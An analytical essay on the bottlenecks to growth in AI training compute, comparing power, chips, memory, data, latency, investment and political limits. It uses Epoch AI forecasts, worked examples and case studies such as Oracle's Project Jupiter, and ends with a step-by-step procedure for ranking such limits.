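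| Lithography machine | 12–18 months | Epoch AI | Little, because ASML's suppliers expand slowly |
| New machines in an existing chip factory | About 2 years | Epoch AI | Little |
| New memory factory | About 2 years | Patel | Pay for production lines in advance |
| New advanced chip factory | 4–5 years, including permits | Epoch AI | Start the permits before the funding is complete |
| Newly trained human researchers | Years | Genewein and colleagues | Hire from rivals, or use AI agents |
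| Safety tests before a release | Weeks | OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 | Add testers and compute, but not faster officials |
| Federal environmental review | 4.5 years on average, 2010–2018 | Epoch AI | Little |
| Approval and adoption of accurate medical AI | 3–5 years | Bengio and colleagues | Little |
| Transmission line | About 10 years | Epoch AI | Very little |

The wait for a lithography machine may now be longer, since ASML's customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030.

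Outbidding other buyers shortens one buyer's wait but doesn't add to total supply. When Meta offered top AI researchers enormous pay packages in 2025, it gained staff that other companies lost. Higher prices increase supply only after suppliers build more capacity or move it from other products, and moving it is much faster. In 2024, Epoch AI expected the supply of high-bandwidth memory to double or triple within a year, largely because memory makers were converting production lines from ordinary memory. Now that ordinary memory is scarce too, any large increase has to wait for new factories. Packaging also expanded quickly, with TSMC planning to go from about 14,500 packaged wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 34,000 by the end of 2024.

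Legal limits depend on political decisions and do not respond to prices in this way. The government restrictions on Anthropic's models in June ended within about five weeks, and a change of policy could shorten an environmental review that money could not speed up. But political decisions can also lengthen a wait without warning, so legal limits are the hardest of these to forecast.

Lead times also get longer as projects get bigger. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's stock of computing adds about a year, because the developer goes from buying chips to needing new data centres, then power plants and finally chip factories. Investors prefer to see a return on one stage before they pay for the next, so longer stages should slow growth. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030, but Epoch AI expected lengthening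 lead times to delay this until around 2035.

The slowdown hasn't started yet. The forecast was based on OpenAI's compute growing 2.2-fold a year, but according to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Investors have evidently been willing to pay for the next stage early, and fast-growing revenue has made that easier.

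### The first ranking on a common scale

Epoch AI's 2024 study was the first to rank the main limits on one scale. For each limit, it estimated the largest training run a single developer could do by 2030 if that were the only limit. It measured training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations such as additions and multiplications. Training GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP | Compared with GPT-4 | Main assumptions |
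|---|---|---|---|
| Power | $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$ | 1,000 to 100,000 times | 2 to 45 gigawatts, spread over several American sites |
| Chips | $10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$ | 5,000 to 250,000 times | Chip production grows 30 to 100 per cent a year |
| Data | $6 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ | 3,000 to 10 million times | Text, images and video from people, with no AI-generated data |
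| Latency | $3 \times 10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ | 150,000 to 5 million times | Networks like those of 2024 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP was likely to be feasible, which would continue the trend of fourfold growth a year. It expected power to be the first limit and chips the second, but the ranges overlap so much that this order is very uncertain. Epoch AI also thought power might be easier to expand than chip production, because the energy industry is less concentrated. American companies added a net 250 gigawatts of gas plants between 2000 and 2010.

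The central estimate for power shows how much these ceilings depend on assumptions about how capacity is divided. If American data-centre capacity grew 15 per cent a year, it would go from 40 gigawatts in 2024 to about 90 in 2030. Other uses would take 60, leaving 30 for AI. Epoch AI assumed that the largest company would get a third of that and put 80 per cent of its share into one training run, which would give the run about 8 gigawatts. It calculated that a run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would need about 6 gigawatts.

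Data has the widest range because the compute a training run needs grows with roughly the square of the data. A developer that doubles its data usually also doubles the size of the model, so the run needs four times as much compute. Epoch AI's high estimate of usable data is 50 times its low one, and squaring that gives most of the 3,000-fold range in the table.

### The latency limit

Latency is the time a calculation or a message between chips takes to complete. Training adjusts the model after each batch of data, so one batch has to finish before the next can start. Within a batch, the calculation goes through the model's layers in order, forwards to make predictions and backwards to work out corrections. Chips that share a layer have to exchange results before they can start the next layer.

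More chips can process a larger batch, but beyond a certain size, a larger batch teaches the model little more. The shortest possible training time is therefore

$$\text{time} = \frac{\text{tokens of data}}{\text{tokens per batch}} \times \text{layers} \times \text{delay per layer}.$$

Epoch AI calculated that the largest model that could finish training in nine months would have 700 trillion parameters, assuming 60 million tokens per batch and a delay of 120 microseconds per layer. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, it would train on $1.4 \times 10^{16}$ tokens, or about 230 million batches. Nine months is about 24 million seconds, so each batch can take a tenth of a second, which is enough for roughly 850 layers. The run would require $6 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP.

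The 120-microsecond delay applies only when the chips that share a layer are in the same eight-chip server. If they are in different servers, the delay rises to about 400 microseconds, and the largest run falls to $7 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP. The range in the table also allows for batches that grow with the model, a possibility Epoch AI considered speculative.

Connecting chips better can relieve the latency limit, but buying more of the same equipment cannot. Epoch AI suggested larger servers as one solution, and Nvidia's recent racks connect 72 chips, nine times as many as each server in the calculation. The limit is therefore probably higher than the 2024 estimate. Even without that improvement, a developer that reached $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP in 2030 and kept increasing its compute fourfold a year would not reach the bottom of the latency range until about 2032.

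### The forecasts against the record

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, updated the forecast. It projected that the largest run of 2030 would take about $10^{29}$ FLOP and 10 gigawatts, on a cluster of chips costing around $200 billion. Epoch AI found no limit that would clearly stop this growth before 2030 and considered investment the largest uncertainty.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues also judged that exponential growth in compute, data and algorithms was "technically feasible until around 2030". They added that experts disagree about energy and data after 2030, and that there is little evidence on whether energy, chip production and spending can keep pace. Their judgement is not a fully independent check, because an Epoch AI researcher was in the writing group. They also present four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation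 and Development (OECD), in which progress by 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and call all four plausible. Saying that growth is technically feasible is therefore a much weaker claim than saying it will probably happen.

Since 2024, the new computing capacity supplied by chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year, in the upper half of the range that Epoch AI expected that year. Epoch AI assumed that chip production would grow 30 to 100 per cent a year and that new chips would be 44 per cent faster each year, which together imply growth of 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year.

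The power forecast now looks too cautious. Epoch AI expected single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, and the Anthropic–Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, already has about 1.1 gigawatts. Cleanview counts 65 gigawatts of American data centres in operation and another 58 under construction. The total could well pass 90 before 2030, although the two counts may define capacity differently. OpenAI alone expects to have more than 10 gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI.

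However, the assumptions about how developers would use this supply look too generous. According to Epoch AI, inference has taken 60 to 80 per cent of the compute at large developers, which leaves far less than the assumed 80 per cent for one training run. The 6-gigawatt figure was also based on runs three times as long as the 72 days Meta took to train Llama 3.1, but by 2025 training times had reportedly settled at around two months. A 72-day run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would need about 17 gigawatts at the efficiency projected in the 2024 study. Chips have since improved faster than projected, which offsets some of the difference.

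Epoch AI also underestimated how quickly AI would use up TSMC's spare capacity. It expected AI chips to take about 20 per cent of the most advanced wafers, and its main forecast did not allow for AI chips taking over that capacity. Chiam and colleagues now forecast that AI will use 86 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2027.

Data has been less of a problem than the low end of its range suggested. Epoch AI thought developers might use up public human text before 2027, but reinforcement learning needs much less of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek used an estimated tens of millions of tokens of human data to train its R1 model to reason, and the model generated trillions more from them.

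These ceilings were all meant to predict the size of training runs, which is now the hardest part to check. The largest run for which Epoch AI has an estimate is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. That is 25 times as much as GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier, so growth was about fourfold a year. But OpenAI's GPT-5 would have needed about $10^{27}$ FLOP to follow the pattern of earlier GPT releases, and it broke that pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* To reach $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP by mid-2030, training runs would have to grow about 3.3-fold a year from Grok 4's level. The supply of chips and power does not rule this out, but developers may prefer to use the compute for experiments and customers.

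### How the named bottleneck moved

In 2023, the usual complaint was a shortage of AI processors. *The AI Infrastructure Gigacycle*, a guide for 2026 from the consultancy Creative Strategies, describes a shift from that shortage to an energy shortage. The data-science podcast SuperDataScience similarly names chips and capital as the limits until 2024, and waits for grid connections and transformers after that. By 2026, Patel and TSMC were citing memory and chip factories as the limits.

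The processor shortage of 2023 was mostly a shortage of packaging capacity and memory. Epoch AI calculated that the two million H100s expected in 2024 would need only about 5 per cent of the capacity of the TSMC process that made them. TSMC could have made many more processors, but it could not package them fast enough, and high-bandwidth memory was nearly sold out until 2026.

The shortage of power hasn't gone away. In 2024, Epoch AI reported that transformers could take up to two years to arrive, and the large ones that power plants use now take three to four. Waits for turbines and the cost of PJM's capacity auction have also risen sharply. Some of these orders are for sites that will open near the end of the decade, so the waits overstate the shortage in 2026. Even so, nothing in these waits suggests that power became plentiful when attention turned to memory.

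Memory supply changed much more, from a glut in 2023 to a shortage in which large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines. The bottleneck moved towards chips and memory because they became scarcer, not because power became easier to get.

People can also exaggerate a limit that gets a lot of attention. SuperDataScience puts the wait for a grid connection at 18 to 36 months and the wait for transformers at another 18 to 24 months "on top of that". But a developer can order transformers while it waits for a connection, so the total wait is only the longer of the two. Few people in the argument over power and memory mention CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside AI chips, although a server can't run without them. The same episode mentions a CPU shortage. Intel's finance chief put the unmet demand in the billions of dollars, and prices for server CPUs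 had risen 10 to 20 per cent within a couple of months.

### The gap to the next limit

Easing the tightest limit helps only until the developer reaches the next one. Suppose that by the end of next year a developer will have power for 300,000 chips, deliveries of 360,000, and enough engineers to keep 450,000 running. It can run 300,000. If it doubles its power supply, it can run 360,000, and the power for another 240,000 goes unused. Its computing capacity has risen by 20 per cent, which is less than two months of growth at a fourfold yearly rate. If it also doubles its chip deliveries, it can run 450,000, and the number of engineers becomes the limit.

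The same reasoning applies to Epoch AI's ceilings. If $C_1$ is the lowest ceiling and $C_2$ the next lowest, removing the lowest one completely allows fourfold growth to continue for another

$$\frac{\ln(C_2/C_1)}{\ln 4}$$

years. The middle of the power range is $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP and Epoch AI's median for chips is $9 \times 10^{29}$, so unlimited power would buy about 13 months. From chips to the middle of the data range is about another year, and from data to latency a little over a year. These gaps are short because the largest runs grow so fast. No single breakthrough in energy or chipmaking would keep that growth going for long unless the other inputs grew too.

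Frontier training runs also use only a small share of the world's total computing capacity. In 2025, a run used about 2.5 per cent of it while it lasted, according to Epoch AI. The 2024 study estimated that one run could use at most about 26 per cent. If runs grow 4.5-fold a year and total capacity grows 2.3-fold, as *AI in 2030* projects, a run would reach that share in about three and a half years, or early 2029. If capacity instead keeps tripling each year, as it did in 2025, a run would reach it in about 2031. The growth of chip supply therefore matters a great deal for 2030, even though no single run is close to using all the chips today.

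In a simplified teaching model from Stanford, energy becomes the bottleneck when students raise the growth of chip production above 80 per cent a year. The accompanying notes describe this as roughly the path of 2025 and 2026. The direction is right, but chips were still scarce in late 2026, so the shift from chips to energy was not yet complete.

### Next year, 2030 and later

The table pairs each period with the limits that could plausibly bind in it and the people who expect them to.

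| Period | Limits that plausibly bind | Who expects this |
|---|---|---|
| Within a year | Memory and advanced chip factories | Patel, TSMC, Chiam and colleagues |
| Within a year | Power | Musk, CSIS, SuperDataScience |
| By 2030 | Power, then chips | Epoch AI in 2024 |
| By 2030 | Lithography machines | Patel |
| By 2030 | Investment | Epoch AI in 2025 and 2026 |
| After 2030 | Energy and good data | Some of the experts whom Bengio and colleagues describe |
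| After 2030 | Latency | Epoch AI in 2024, if networks do not improve |
| After human-level AI | Testing | Genewein and colleagues |

Over the next year, memory and chip factories are more likely than power to be the tightest limit across the industry as a whole, because no large new factories will open in time and nearly all existing chips are in use. Power will still be the tightest limit for many individual sites. A government order or court ruling could become a tighter limit than either within days, but only for the models or companies it covers.

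Which limit matters most in 2030 depends on decisions that companies are making now. An advanced chip factory that takes four to five years to build has to be started by about the end of 2026 to produce anything in 2030, and a gas turbine has to be ordered by 2027. Almost every physical limit in the lead-time table can give way by 2030 if somebody pays for new capacity early enough. Investment is therefore the most likely limit for 2030, although a shortage of money would show up as a shortage of the chips or power that companies had failed to order.

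After 2030, the slowest parts matter more. A transmission line that a utility starts planning today would start carrying electricity around 2036. By then, if the largest training run kept growing fourfold each year, it would have passed every ceiling in Epoch AI's 2024 study, including the top of the range for data.

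## Why the same evidence yields different rankings

Two people can agree on every lead time and still disagree about the worst bottleneck because they are ranking different things. One may care about the best model inside a laboratory and the other about what the public can use. They may also be thinking of different companies or countries. Or one may want a small improvement now while the other wants to remove a limit altogether.

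### Which outcome

*Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model and then suspended new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. The chip shortage limited how many people could use the model, but didn't stop Moonshot from building or releasing it.

Moonshot and its rival Z.ai now face two more limits. American developers have become better at blocking distillation, and a US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects these limits to affect different releases, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Blocking distillation mostly hurts post-training, which developers rely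 on for interim updates, while the chip rule hurts the large pre-training runs behind flagship models.

Z.ai had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November. Safeguards against distillation have already delayed it, and the chip rule could push it into 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai did release GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing, smaller model. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the founder of a Chinese company that builds applications said such companies have hardly noticed the chip rule, because few of them train their own models.

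The choice of outcome also affects how severe the worldwide chip shortage looks. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing capacity of the chips grew 2.6-fold. Supply therefore looks much less tight if the outcome is agent use than if it is training, although demand for agents is also growing quickly.

Even "the best internal model" can mean different things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. If AI improved mainly in narrow capabilities, a shortage of good medical data, for example, might hold back medical AI without slowing AI research at all.

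### Whose progress

Moonshot rents most of its training compute and prefers overseas providers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that its major releases could come every 12 months or more, instead of every six, if it lost all overseas access.

The effect on China as a whole would be smaller. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of the country's AI compute (Hindustan Times, *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*). If Chinese compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year, losing a quarter of it once would delay that growth by $\ln(1/0.75)/\ln 4$ years, or 2.5 months. At twofold growth, the delay would be five months. The delay would keep growing if Chinese companies had also been counting on overseas chips for future growth. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*,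 puts the possible lag behind competitors at up to nine months.

The loss to the world could be close to zero, because the chips' owners can rent them to somebody else. SpaceX recently found no chips to rent, so other customers would probably take these quickly.

The same applies to buildings. In March, Oracle and OpenAI dropped a planned expansion of their Texas data centre after long talks about financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Meta then considered leasing the site, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). If another company uses the site, OpenAI has given up capacity but the industry has lost at most some time.

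Another confusion comes from treating comparisons between countries as rankings within one. Asia Times quoted Musk as predicting that companies would have more chips than they could turn on, "except for China". *The Mirror Scarcity* (University of Washington, 2026) describes the United States as short of connected electricity and China as short of chips. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes China's expansion of its power supply as its main advantage. These sources are good evidence that electricity is scarcer in America than in China, but they don't show that it is scarcer than chips within America. TSMC's unmet orders suggest that chips are still the scarcer of the two there.

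### Easing a limit or removing it

Suppose a company has 820 chips but power for only 800, and that failures waste 10 per cent of their running time. One per cent more power would raise useful output by one per cent. Cutting the wasted time by one per cent, from 10 to 9.9 per cent of the total, would raise output by only 0.11 per cent, so by this test power matters nine times as much as failures.

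But unlimited power would add only 2.5 per cent, because the company has 20 more chips to plug in. Eliminating failures would add 11 per cent. A manager with a small budget should therefore start with power, while an engineer who thinks failures can be almost eliminated should start with failures. They disagree about the bottleneck only because they are considering changes of different sizes.

### When two inputs are scarce together

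If a company has exactly 800 chips and just enough power to run them, adding only chips or only power won't raise output. Someone who considers each input separately will therefore conclude that neither is a bottleneck, even though adding 100 chips and the power to run them would raise output by 12.5 per cent.

Delays have the same problem. Suppose power for a data centre arrives six months late and the chips arrive four months late. Getting only the power on time saves two months, because the site still has to wait for chips, and getting only the chips on time saves nothing. Getting both on time saves six months, which is more than the two separate savings combined.

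One way to divide the six months is to imagine fixing the problems in every possible order and average the results. Economists call this the Shapley value.

| Order of repair | Months credited to power | Months credited to chips |
|---|---|---|
| Power, then chips | 2 | 4 |
| Chips, then power | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 2 |

The averages add up to the real delay, so they help explain what went wrong, but they are a poor guide to what to fix. A company that can afford only one repair will save two months by choosing power and nothing by choosing chips, whatever the averages are.

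### Project Jupiter

Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico has been delayed for several reasons. In early November, its completed buildings still had no power, according to KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026). The project would appear in a count of power shortages and in a count of political obstacles, so adding the two counts would include it twice.

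The campus's fuel cells need gas from a 17-mile pipeline costing about $60 million. Only 0.63 miles of the proposed route crossed state land, but in March the state refused to lease that land (KANW, *NM state land commissioner rejects application for gas pipeline*, 2026). The land commissioner refused again in July, citing emissions and the burden on the state's water (Bowling, *New Mexico land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter-related pipeline*, 2026). The pipeline company then said it expected to start service in February 2027 instead of August 2026 (KANW, *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027*, 2026). Building the other 96 per cent of the route would not ease this limit even slightly, because the pipeline can't deliver gas until it is complete.

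The fuel cells also need an air permit. Oracle changed the fuel cells' design in October, and lawyers for the state's environment department replied that the application was "not ready for primetime". In November the department and the developers asked to cancel the December hearing, so the decision will probably fall to the administration of Governor-elect Deb Haaland, who has promised to pause new large data-centre projects when she takes office. KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that lawmakers are considering a moratorium that could last 18 months.

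The buildings need both gas and a permit to have power. There may also be an operational cause. Fortune (2025) reported that Oracle had delayed some data centres for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of labour and materials. The researcher Jonathan Koomey thought Jupiter was likely to be one of them, but this was a guess.

Oracle is considering bringing gas to Project Jupiter by truck, as it has done for more than a year at a data centre in Salt Lake City (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*). With trucks, gas supply would hinder the project rather than block it, at least for the first buildings. The pipeline is expected to carry 400,000 dekatherms of gas a day. If one tanker held about 900, fully replacing the pipeline would take about 440 deliveries a day.

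The delay to AI could still be small. Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project* reports that Oracle used its force majeure notice to ask for relief from rent if construction delays affect the planned 2028 opening, and that Oracle denies it is leaving the project. A pipeline that starts in February 2027 would be six months late but might be in time for a 2028 opening.

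Solutions can lead to double counting too. On 3 December, President Trump signed a law that speeds up approvals for power plants and pipelines and makes it harder to challenge them in court, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs law to speed up energy projects*. If the law brings a power plant online a year early, that year is a gain from easing both a power limit and a political one, so crediting the full year to each would count it twice.

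### How companies even out their limits

A company with chips in storage will usually buy fewer chips and more power next time. Suppose a chip costs $40,000 and a powered slot costs $10,000. A company that buys 1,000 chips and 800 slots spends $48 million and can run 800 chips. For the same money, it could have bought 960 of each and run 20 per cent more chips.

Once the company has made this correction, adding only chips or only slots would gain it nothing. Well-run companies therefore tend to have several limits that constrain them about equally, and a small error in measuring any of them can change the ranking. When one limit is clearly tighter than the rest, it is usually one that nobody expected or that money can't ease quickly.

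Anthropic's recent expansion is an example of this balancing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes $34.5 billion of loans for more than one gigawatt of Google's chips, and about $15.2 billion for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Anthropic worked with several developers, so it could use their existing power connections and permits instead of waiting for one company to develop every site.

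Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the tightest limit in the near term, but this depends partly on suppliers. Broadcom, which helps make Anthropic's chips, has guaranteed most of the loans that pay for them. Lenders charge 5.75 per cent on the largest guaranteed part and 8.5 per cent on the part without a guarantee. The unguaranteed part would also be repaid later if Anthropic defaulted, so the guarantee lowers the rate by at most 2.75 percentage points, or $660 million a year on the $24 billion borrowed at 5.75 per cent. Without Broadcom's support, money would be a larger friction for Anthropic, and perhaps a block if lenders refused to provide the full amount.

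### Who says what is scarce

Many statements about bottlenecks come from people who would profit if others believed them. Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings* quotes a warning from Nvidia's Huang that China would win the AI race because of its lower energy costs and looser regulations. Cheaper power and fewer rules in America would let Nvidia's customers install more chips. OpenAI had warned of an "electron gap" a month earlier. It needs enormous amounts of electricity and would benefit if the government helped supply it.

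Opponents of a project have interests too. According to KRWG's *Report critical of Project Jupiter back online after attorney’s legal threats* (2026), Oracle dismissed a critical report on Project Jupiter because the groups that commissioned it were suing the project. One of the report's publishers is indeed suing the county over its approval of the project. But Oracle has at least as much at stake, so its objection is a reason to check the report's claims rather than ignore them.

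Statements against the speaker's own interest are better evidence. In August, as the pipeline's start date slipped, Oracle said that Jupiter "remains on schedule". Its later force majeure notice is a better sign of what it expected, although the notice could also save Oracle rent. Tencent's president told analysts that the new US rule would slow the training of its models, and a listed company has little reason to exaggerate bad news to its investors.

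### A worked ranking

The illustration below puts five hypothetical problems on one scale for a developer whose compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year. It uses the conversions derived earlier for one-off losses and slower growth.

- **Unpowered chips:** The developer can't power 20 per cent of its chips, which sets it back 1.9 months.
- **Safety work:** Moving 10 per cent of its compute to safety work sets it back 0.9 months.
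- **Slower growth:** Compute growth falls to 2.5-fold a year, about the rate at which chip sales are growing. A three-year wait becomes $3 \times \ln 4/\ln 2.5 \approx 4.5$ years, a delay of 18.5 months.
- **Release hold:** Each finished model waits three months before release, far longer than the 13 days that GPT-5.6 waited. Users get it three months late, but internal research continues.
- **Halt:** Each year there is a 5 per cent chance that a government or court stops development for two years. The average cost is $0.05 \times 24 = 1.2$ months a year, or 3.6 months over three years. The chance of at least one halt in three years is only 14 per cent, so the typical (median) cost is zero.

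The figures below are delays in months.

| What someone wants to know | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Typical delay to an internal model due in three years | Slower growth 18.5, unpowered chips 1.9, safety work 0.9, release hold 0, halt 0 |
| Typical delay to a public release due in three years | Slower growth 18.5, release hold 3, unpowered chips 1.9, safety work 0.9, halt 0 |
| Average delay to that release | Slower growth 18.5, halt 3.6, release hold 3, unpowered chips 1.9, safety work 0.9 |
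| Delay to that release if one halt happens | Halt 24, slower growth 18.5, release hold 3, unpowered chips 1.9, safety work 0.9 |
| Typical delay to an internal model due in three months | Unpowered chips 1.9, slower growth 1.5, safety work 0.9, release hold 0, halt 0 |
| Typical delay to a public release due in three months | Release hold 3, unpowered chips 1.9, slower growth 1.5, safety work 0.9, halt 0 |

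Four of the five problems rank first in at least one row, although every row uses the same assumptions about the developer. Slower growth does more harm than the unpowered chips for any milestone more than about four months away. For a three-year milestone, a one-off loss would have to take 88 per cent of the developer's compute to do as much harm as slower growth.

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results for a model due in three years.

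| Changed assumption | New delay |
|---|---|
| Algorithms improve threefold a year, whatever happens to compute | Slower growth 8.4 months, unpowered chips 1.1, safety work 0.5 |
| Compute growth falls only to 3.5-fold | Slower growth 3.8 months |
| The share of chips with power starts at 80 per cent and falls by another fifth every year | Unpowered chips 9.2 months |
| Research stops during each release hold, and a new model otherwise takes six months | Release hold 18 months |
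| The yearly chance of a halt is 10 per cent | Halt 7.2 months on average |

Slower compute growth still ranks first after any one of these changes, but power ranks first if two occur together: compute growth falls only to 3.5-fold and the power shortage worsens every year. The estimated effect of the release hold varies most. It ranges from no effect on internal research to nearly as much harm as slower compute growth, depending only on whether researchers can keep working during the hold.

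The figure for the halt is probably too high if chip factories keep running, because developers would restart with much more compute than they had before and could recover some of the lost time. But the typical delay of zero is misleading if a halt becomes likely, because it stays at zero until the yearly chance of a halt reaches about 21 per cent, and then jumps.

The claim that electricity is the tightest limit holds for a company with idle chips and a model due soon. Over three years, it holds only if the shortage gets worse, because a constant shortage causes a one-off loss. The case for chips is stronger over three years if chip supply is what slows growth. But a lack of power or money could cause exactly the same slowdown, so the calculation alone can't settle which of the three is the tightest limit.

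A different version of the claim for research still holds. The 18.5-month figure assumes, as Whitfill and colleagues do, that capability grows in proportion to compute. If researchers or AI systems could improve algorithms independently of compute, they could cancel the whole slowdown by raising algorithmic efficiency 4.8-fold a year instead of threefold, which is about 43 per cent faster on a logarithmic scale. METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before makes this plausible, though it does not directly measure algorithmic efficiency.

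Safety work's use of compute never ranks as the top bottleneck, even if its share is doubled to 20 per cent. The broader claim about safety and politics still holds for users waiting for the next release and for anyone mainly worried about the worst case. It also depends on whether the ranking concerns one company's progress or the whole industry's. If a government holds back one company's model, users may have a rival's model of similar quality, so the industry's delay can be much shorter than the company's.

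### A procedure for ranking bottlenecks

1. State the outcome, the actor and the date. "The best model that any American company has released by the end of 2029" is specific enough.
2. For each limit, estimate when the actor would reach the outcome with the limit as it is, with the limit eased by a stated amount, and with the limit gone.
3. Decide whether each limit causes a one-off loss or slower growth, and convert it into months.
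4. Repeat the estimate with pairs of limits eased together. If the joint saving is larger than the two separate savings combined, the inputs are scarce together.
5. List each delayed project once, with all of its causes beside it.
6. Give rare events their own line, with the probability, the average cost and the cost if they happen.
7. Check who supplied each number and what they sell, and look for evidence from people who had something to lose by providing it.
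8. Change the least certain assumptions, first separately and then together. If the order changes, state the condition that changes it instead of giving a single ranking.
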